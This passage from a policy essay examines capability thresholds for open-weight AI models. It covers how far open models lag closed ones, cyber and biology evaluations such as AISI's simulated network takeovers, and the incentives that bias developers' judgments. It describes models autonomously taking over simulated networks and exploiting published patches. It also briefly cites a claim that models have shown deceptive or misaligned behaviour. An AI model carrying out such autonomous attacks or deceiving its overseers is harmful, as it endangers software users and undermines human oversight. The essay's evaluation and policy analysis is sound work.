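| AISI, long cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | about 4 to 5 months | 6 to 7 months |
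| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 64 days | 93 days |

On either count, the two cyber estimates largely agree, and the lag appears to lengthen between July and October mostly because of the method. The lag at release is the relevant measure for defenders who want to know how much warning they will get before the next open model.

Open models were further behind on AISI's long tests than on its short ones. The short tests each examine a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, while the long ones require a model to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. The seven-month figure comes from a long test whose attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the larger lag on long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open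 models' performance, so the lag might be slightly shorter for a determined attacker.

Open models also do better on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a published test. Part of the gap between the general and cyber figures may have the same cause. Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months between January and May 2026, also shorter than its own cyber figure.

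The delay can also be much longer than average for the most dangerous abilities. The Decoder reported that when British and American government testers tried the open model Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, it did much worse than the leading American models and could not reach the hardest stages of an attack. However, companies may have first had an ability earlier than all these estimates indicate. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

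None of the figures measures ability in biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other abilities. The figures also show a lead for closed developers that no agreement protects. If the developer of the world's best model published its weights, there would be no buffer.

Open models' lag behind closed ones helps a threshold compromise in one way. As long as closed models stay ahead, a closed model will usually cross a threshold several months before an open one. If the closed model's owner shares evidence from it, the parties can use that evidence to prepare for the argument about the open model.

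### What defenders did with one buffer

Events in 2026 give a rough test of the idea. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers could get models with similar abilities.

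Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues judge that it has strong abilities of the same kind. The buffer for this ability lasted about four months. It lasted longer if the threshold is fully matching Mythos Preview, since GLM-5.3 still scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's cyber index. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but their main point about the date does not depend on their view of its safeguards.

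Finding a software flaw is only the first step in protecting people from it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox repairs to attack people who had not yet received them.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who favours open models, thinks people overrated the danger from the start. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become an open model in April. His reason was that there was little public sign of greater harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By the end of October a wave of serious vulnerabilities had come to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in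 how the whole industry handles software.

His observation is useful evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about April, because defenders had already been working for four months by August. Few attacks would follow GLM-5.3 whether the buffer had worked or the danger had never been great. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how many of the 10,000 flaws companies had repaired by August, and how many of the repaired flaws GLM-5.3 could have found and exploited.

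### Who has to produce the evidence

Waiting helps only if somebody produces evidence in the meantime, and researchers disagree about how far policy should wait for it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and other academics, argued that disagreement about AI's risks was leaving policymakers without clear guidance. It called for more openness from developers, monitoring of harm after release, and research into how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. It also called for a blueprint that maps conditions to policy responses, so that governments would have a candidate response ready if a certain capability or harm appeared.

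A compromise based on a capability threshold is an if-then commitment on the scale of public policy. Planning the response early would save time when the threshold is crossed and let people discuss the plan before they know which companies it will hurt. However, a condition such as "demonstrated harm" may be met too late for open-weight models, because released weights cannot be recalled.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can itself cause delay. They noted that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to put off regulation. The available evidence about AI is also lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers can measure familiar harms more easily than unprecedented ones. The three therefore argued that the first task of regulation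 should be to produce evidence. Their fifteen goals include model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The two positions are largely compatible. Supporters of both want more research and disclosure, and a government could adopt a blueprint for later restrictions while immediately requiring companies to reveal what they know. Bommasani, Casper and Hadfield-Menell even coauthored the 2026 paper on open-weight risk management with nineteen others. It lists 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Another is whether filtering training data, which has worked in some trials for biology, can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge.

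They differ most over who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is unclear. If developers must prove safety, a useful model could stay closed for years because no test can satisfy everyone. Irreversibility is a reason to put some of the burden on developers when the possible harm is very large, but the option-value example shows that doing so is worthwhile only if a good test exists or is on its way.

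Rules that produce evidence are easier to defend than early restrictions, since far less is lost if the danger never comes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this case for testing infrastructure and recommends planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Some openness advocates also have reasons to fund this work. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open models that meet set performance and safety standards. Better safeguards would let more models stay open above a threshold, which would leave less to dispute.

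Work on tests and safeguards should begin when the parties sign. If a reliable test or safeguard takes two years to develop and open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, a project that starts when a closed model first shows the dangerous ability will finish more than a year after an open model has it.

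## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Even if the tests are ready when a new model arrives, somebody has to decide whether the results show that it has crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure directly whether a model "helps a novice make a biological weapon". Evaluators have to imagine a particular misuse, choose a test that stands in for it, get the best performance they can out of the model, allow for what the test may have missed, and give a verdict. People who want different verdicts can sincerely disagree at every step.

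### From a named capability to a declared crossing

Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI model and how. In Karnofsky's tripwire, this person has no deep expertise. If they had a biology degree, a weaker model might be enough to cross the line. Careful wording only partly solves this problem. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is "Critical" in computer security if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a target must be.

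Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, such as a virology exam or an attack on a simulated network. A model may do well on an exam and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. The questions may also have been in its training data. OpenAI's model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried about such contamination and built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

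Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators gave it poor tools, clumsy instructions or too little time, so even repeated failures cannot prove that it lacks the ability. One success does prove that the model can do the task under the test conditions. In the April 2026 tests described in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models could process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in each simulated attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared the limit. A failure in those tests therefore shows only that the model did not succeed within that limit. With open weights, attackers can also retrain the model and keep looking for better methods for years.

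Because tests miss some abilities, a rule can include a safety margin and restrict models that seem to be somewhat below the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of if-then commitments, required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. The size of the margin is a value judgment, since a wider margin stops more dangerous models but also restricts more harmless ones. An openness advocate who agreed to a threshold at a score of 100 may find that restrictions begin at 70 because of a 30-point margin. If the agreement does not mention a margin, both sides can say they are following the agreement.

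Finally, somebody weighs the test results and expert opinions and gives a verdict. "We cannot rule out that the model has crossed" is a much weaker finding than "the model has been shown to have crossed", and OpenAI issued both kinds about Astra in 2026. On 7 August it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and on 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that the model was. OpenAI acted on the weaker finding by tightening its security and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. A compromise that restricts "models that reach the threshold" leaves it unclear which finding counts, and therefore whether the restriction would have applied to Astra during the 25 days between the two findings.

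### The zone of ambiguity in biology

The gap between the two findings has lasted much longer in biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These included filters to block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards. It had not yet determined whether Opus 4 did, but applied them anyway and said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

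Nine months later, in February 2026, the company still did not know whether its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick, easy biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long wet-lab trial, in which people do physical experiments, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

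Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models on suspicion alone. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and it found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of the policy, concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single risk line that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risks, yet late enough for a campaign for worldwide action to have a realistic chance. A threshold compromise for open models needs such a line, because it has to bind developers who may not share such suspicions.

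*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. It may not be the trial Anthropic supported, since Karnofsky wrote six days later that the results of that trial were still to come. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters.

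Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked without guidance, and with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

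The other results looked better for AI, with the AI group succeeding more often in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

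The trial was too small to show that the models gave beginners no real help, although an openness advocate can cite its main result as evidence for that conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

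Suppose a compromise set the threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success at a typical task. The trial's best estimate is below 2, but its range includes 2. If the parties' rule applied whenever a crossing could not be ruled out, they would have to restrict the models. If somebody had to show a crossing first, the models would stay open. With the threshold set at tripling the chance, the models would stay open under either rule. The same trial can therefore settle whether one threshold has been crossed but not another, and when the parties sign, they don't know which result they will get.

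Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for analysis, so more skilled users might have gained more. But a real attempt would be harder, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or combine the tasks into a single project.

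The trial was also slow, with nearly eight months between the first session and publication. If open models lag in biology by the four to seven months that AISI found for cyber abilities, people could have downloaded models as good as the tested ones before the results were published. The trial offers little reassurance about the leading models of late 2026, which were far stronger than those of mid-2025.

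### Clearer evidence in cybersecurity

Evidence about cyber abilities came faster, mainly from AISI's simulated networks. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The table shows AISI's results for 2026 by month of publication. The May results come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

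| Published | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | none |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | none |
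| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, people could still dispute what the results meant. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, because The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. Epoch AI noted that sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber tests and had been released without catastrophe.

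The AI Security Institute (AISI) answered part of this doubt by building harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per takeover, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for much longer. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

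Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits of the result: AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The first matters least for a capability threshold, especially for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards anyway. The missing defenders and the setup error make the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also shows a level the models have not reached: GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the testing company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its "Elite" ones. People can still argue about how many real systems are at risk, but after December it is hard to argue that the models' ability is small.

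The evidence came quickly because the model carries out the whole attack itself. AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times within four days, without recruiting beginners or waiting for cells to grow, and each time the model either took over the network or did not. A simulated network also resembles a real one much more closely than a virology exam resembles laboratory work.

Evaluators can therefore tell most easily whether a model has crossed a threshold when the threshold concerns something the model does alone on a computer, and when they can check the outcome objectively and repeat the test within days. Taking over a network and finding unknown software flaws both meet these conditions. It is much harder to tell when the threshold concerns how much a model helps people do something in the physical world. Tying a biological threshold to an exam score would make it easy to judge, but models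 already pass most of the quick tests, so the parties would be agreeing to immediate restriction. Openness advocates would have good reason to refuse, because the models in the trial were chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks, yet the people using them were no more likely to complete the central tasks.

Even a clear result may come too late. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every finished one, so nobody had a partial success on that network to warn them that the next model would take it over. AISI published its evidence three months after OpenAI declared Astra Critical. If OpenAI had released the weights in September, anyone could have had them before AISI published. Since both Astra models succeeded in every finished run, the test also cannot measure how far their abilities exceed what it requires. AISI will need a harder network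 to measure the next model.

### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

Uncertainty about a threshold can also change how people behave before they reach it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem for climate change, where countries may together pass a tipping point that nobody can locate exactly. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they had 500 students play one of five versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each version.

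Every player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The players first made non-binding pledges and then decided how many chips to buy. In one version they knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the others they knew only a range around 150, and a computer picked the threshold at random from that range after they had paid.

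| Threshold in chips | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 with certainty; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None with certainty; 1 group reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second version and the third, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. A player who holds back a €1 chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have paid her €0.05. Suppose the group would otherwise buy just enough chips to be completely safe. If the range is 10 chips wide, one missing chip adds a 10% chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so she is better off contributing. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss falls to €0.75, and she is better off holding back. The saving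 and the expected loss are equal at a width of about 15.8 chips.

More information helps only if it narrows the range enough. Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* describes a later experiment in which groups received a warning about where the threshold lay. Groups cooperated significantly more when the warning gave a range of $108 to $132 than when it gave a range of $84 to $156. The researchers estimated that a warning has to come within about 10% of the true value to make a meaningful difference.

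AI developers are in a similar position if they all want to avoid a disaster but don't know which level of ability would make one likely. Each can reason that its next release probably won't cause the disaster, while the benefits of releasing it are certain. The experiments suggest that restraint easily breaks down under these conditions, even among people who agree that the danger is real. The evidence on biological risk is uncertain enough to make this a serious concern, although nobody can convert that evidence into a number of chips.

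But the parties to a threshold compromise differ from the students, who all knew that missing the threshold would cost them €15. Openness advocates may doubt that a disaster would follow, or may fear concentrated power more. An earlier study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), found that cooperation survived uncertainty about how bad the impact would be. That finding probably does not apply to AI, because the AI dispute is partly about whether there is a serious danger at all.

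The students' contributions also added up, so one generous player could make up for a selfish one. But if a single developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the other developers' restraint cannot make up for it. In other respects, cooperation is easier for AI developers, because there are few of them at the frontier, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can punish those who break a rule. The students played the real game only once and could not punish anyone.

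Unlike a climate tipping point, a capability threshold is a line that people choose. They can put it at a level that evaluators can measure, even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. An uncertain threshold may also be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, notes that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

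### The interests of the judge

In the game, a computer chose the threshold and no player could influence it, but an AI company that tests its own model has a strong interest in the result. In 2026, Karnofsky described this problem at Anthropic with unusual frankness. Under the company's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed the next biological threshold, or the one for automating AI research, would have required it to pause or slow development even if its competitors did not. He thought this could do the company great damage with little visible benefit to the public. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

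Karnofsky's account should be read with some caution, because he had pushed for Anthropic to drop its implied commitment to pause and used the pressure as one of his arguments. But he was also admitting something unflattering about his employer, and his account is plausible. When the evidence is ambiguous, people can reach the convenient conclusion without lying, by asking for one more test, choosing a narrower threat model, or deciding that a wide statistical range shows nothing.

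The pressure against declaring a threshold crossed depends on how much the developer would lose by doing so. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without being sure that Opus 4 needed it, and later said that it had been able to implement the safeguards at a reasonable cost. OpenAI also acted before it was sure about Astra, and its policy let it release the model once it judged the safeguards sufficient. These examples are encouraging, but both companies could still sell their models. The developer of an open model that crosses a threshold may have to give up publishing it. It would then be under more pressure than Anthropic was in May 2025, and might reach the opposite conclusion from evidence of the same quality.

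Other judges could be biased towards declaring a crossing. A company that sells closed models may benefit if the public thinks its newest model is extraordinarily powerful, or if a rule stops its open competitors from publishing theirs. The sceptics therefore had reason to be suspicious at first of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, although AISI's tests then confirmed a large advance. Independent judges could reduce both kinds of bias, but they would still have to choose between "cannot rule out" and "has been shown" as the standard of proof.

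People can also move a threshold without announcing it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists promises people might have made in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. According to the essay, models have since met, or nearly met, every condition on its list, and development has continued. It proposes that companies now act as if they had made those promises, and pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. One objection is that some of these thresholds may not really have been crossed. The essay argues in response that a model should be restricted when it looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

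Applying the "cannot rule out" standard to the past has an obvious weakness. Nobody signed these promises at the time, and anyone who writes them today already knows which abilities models have acquired. People may also have had good reasons to change their minds. A threshold set in 2020 could have been a poor guide to danger, and experience with models that crossed it could have shown this. But someone who has learned from experience will give the same explanation as someone who finds the old threshold inconvenient. The parties to a compromise can guard against this by writing down in advance what evidence would justify moving a threshold, and by agreeing that the burden of keeping it does not count as evidence.

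The essay is right that unwritten expectations put little pressure on anyone. Written thresholds have had more effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards before they were certain that a model had crossed one. But Anthropic also removed the pause requirement from its policy before it had declared that any model had reached the level that would have triggered it.

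## How stakes and lobbying change as a threshold approaches

Anthropic was under pressure not to declare a crossing because of what it would lose by doing so. The deferred-conflict argument assumes that such losses grow after the parties sign, so they fight harder over a restriction at the crossing than they would have at the start. Four changes could have this effect: the model becomes more valuable to its owner, more firms and users depend on it, the losses fall on a few identifiable companies, and foreign rivals get closer. Any of these can happen without the others, and some also help the advocates of restriction.

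### Why the same restriction costs more later

OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, had passed $100 billion by September 2026. A rule that holds back a leading model for three months therefore probably costs its owner much more than it would have a year earlier.

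However, a company that publishes its weights has more reason to stop as its models become more valuable. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay against restricting open models, notes that Meta long championed open release, but in 2025 delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls. Meta cited safety, but a company can also charge more for a model that nobody else has. Once a company decides to sell access, a ban on publishing such models does it little harm and may hold back its competitors.

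Companies that use open models have more to lose from such a ban. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes the business interests behind opposition to a possible American ban on Chinese open models. Nvidia makes the chips people need to run the models. Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, gets cheaper models and some leverage over its suppliers' prices. Firms like these join the dispute when open models become good enough to use, so the openness camp can grow even while some developers leave it. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Many were probably experiments that nobody uses, but a business that relies on one has a reason to oppose any rule that would cut off access to future Qwen models.

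Lobbying can also grow if the same total loss falls on fewer companies. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Everyone in a large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, so most leave the work to others.

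Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction will cost $1 billion to whichever developer crosses the threshold first. When the parties sign the compromise, 20 developers each have a 5% chance of crossing first, so each expects to lose $50 million. A lobbying campaign that lowers the chance of restriction by ten percentage points is worth $5 million to each of them, and each would rather let the other 19 pay for it. Once one developer reaches the threshold and knows it will bear the whole loss, the same campaign is worth $100 million to that developer, and it can no longer hope that someone else will pay.

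Suppose the restriction would also protect 100 million people from a risk, and each values the protection at $20. The developer's campaign then costs them $200 million in total, twice what the developer gains. But each person loses only $2, too little to make a counter-campaign worth anyone's time.

This example leaves out the other 19 developers, who may be pleased to see a competitor restricted. They are also few and rich, so they can lobby too. Once everyone knows which developer will lose, the others can see that they may gain, and the isolated developer may find that the rest of its industry is content to let the rule stand. Olson's argument therefore implies that there will be more lobbying when a developer crosses the threshold, but not necessarily that all of it will oppose restriction.

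Foreign competition has a similarly mixed effect. A country whose developers are far ahead can restrict them for a few months without losing its lead, but a country with a narrow lead might lose it. In November 2026, two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which they compared with Claude Mythos Preview from five months earlier. Five months is only slightly less than six, and both are within AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

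Politicians use the narrow lead to argue for opposite policies. When some industry leaders called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The two chairmen treat the same competition as a reason to limit the use of Chinese models. A government could accept both arguments by leaving its own developers alone and restricting foreign ones, but people abroad could still download a dangerous model.

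### How waiting entrenches each side

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their chairmen's report is the most detailed official account of how open models become hard to remove. The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and that much of this use is hard to track.

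Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) repeats some of the committees' figures. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American servers, and its assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A government could not end this use by blocking payments or contracts. It would have to order American companies to stop using software they already have.

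The chairmen compare the situation with that of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that their products threatened American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying them because they were cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairmen argue that AI models are harder to trace than radio masts because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

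The comparison is less convincing on how hard replacement would be. The chairmen themselves write that replacing these models can take "months of work", and a company that switches models does not have to replace equipment on masts. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises their warning as saying that replacement could take several years and billions of dollars. That may be right for the whole economy if nobody knows where the models are. For a single company, the dependence seems real but moderate.

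Existing copies of open models may soften the dispute a little. If a government restricts the next Qwen, Airbnb can keep using the current one and loses only the upgrade. But an upgrade that crosses the threshold may be unusually valuable, because it can do things no earlier open model could.

The chairmen's recommendations are better evidence of entrenchment than the Huawei comparison. The chairmen regard Chinese open models as a security risk, yet their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, since the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. Even these critics now assume that American businesses want cheap open weights, and they propose changing the supplier. Depending on Chinese models is also risky for users. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese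 government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company that chose open models to avoid relying on a few suppliers could end up relying on one that no longer releases its models openly.

Restriction can become just as hard to undo. AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that companies were converging on an unspoken rule of keeping frontier models closed and openly releasing only weaker ones. Its main example was OpenAI, which released an open model two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. This rule is stricter than a threshold compromise because it keeps the best model closed even if that model is harmless, and the limit moves whenever a closed developer makes a better one.

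Laws can reinforce the habit. The essay describes a "regulatory cliff" in American state proposals, which exempt cheap or small models but expose the developers of larger ones to uncertain liability and give them no clear way to comply. Courts and agencies then look to industry practice to decide what counts as reasonable care, and closed developers, who can monitor their users, have set most of that practice. An open release therefore looks more negligent the longer this continues.

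A licensing body would give more people a direct interest in keeping the restriction. Its staff would depend on the restriction for their jobs, and a company that had spent heavily on a licence would not want competitors to operate without one. The essay reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for licensing frontier developers. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of companies.

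Some of the essay is out of date. It held that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, but AISI's results with the two Astra models make that claim untenable in computer security. The rule it described was also mainly American, and in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which Forlini describes as rivalling the best American models. But the essay's account of how restriction perpetuates itself does not depend on either point. Openness advocates still have reason to worry that a temporary limit would outlast the danger, although a later legislature can abolish a licensing body.

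### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* adds up the spending reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, covers the first half of 2026. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's spending for the third quarter. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analyses campaign money using federal records of super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections.

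| Spending | Period | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | January 2024 to September 2026 | about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026 | POGO |
| The same three companies | July to September 2026 | about $7.5 million, up 61% in a year | POGO |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | $2.22 million, nearly double | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $3.53 million, nearly triple | digi.no |
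| Google | January to June 2026 | about $6.5 million, little changed | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June 2026 | about $5 million, little changed | digi.no |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Gifts by AI companies and their leaders to industry political groups | Before the 2026 midterm elections | over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Two AI super PAC networks | 2026 primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |

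The newer AI companies clearly spend more on lobbying than they did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $7.5 million in the third, based on POGO's percentages. The first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors, so there is no comparable campaign spending from the 2024 elections. The lobbying and campaign amounts should not be added together, and the $180 million in donations includes money that the groups had not yet spent.

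It is much harder to show that an approaching threshold caused the increase. A lobbying report gives a single total for all subjects, so the same figure may cover open weights, data centres, chip exports and competition law. The companies have also grown. If the AI market more than doubled in a year, these three companies may be spending a smaller share of their income on lobbying despite the 61% rise. Google develops frontier models too, but its lobbying barely changed. The lobbyists and policy experts in digi.no's summary attribute the increase to several simultaneous political fights and to the companies building a permanent presence in Washington, which any large new industry might want.

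Public First, a rival network, supports tighter rules than Leading the Future does. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be used for elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money" opposed regulation. None of these totals measures how much anyone spent for or against open weights.

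The two networks spent $21.3 million, about two-fifths of their primary money, for and against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and told The Intercept that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

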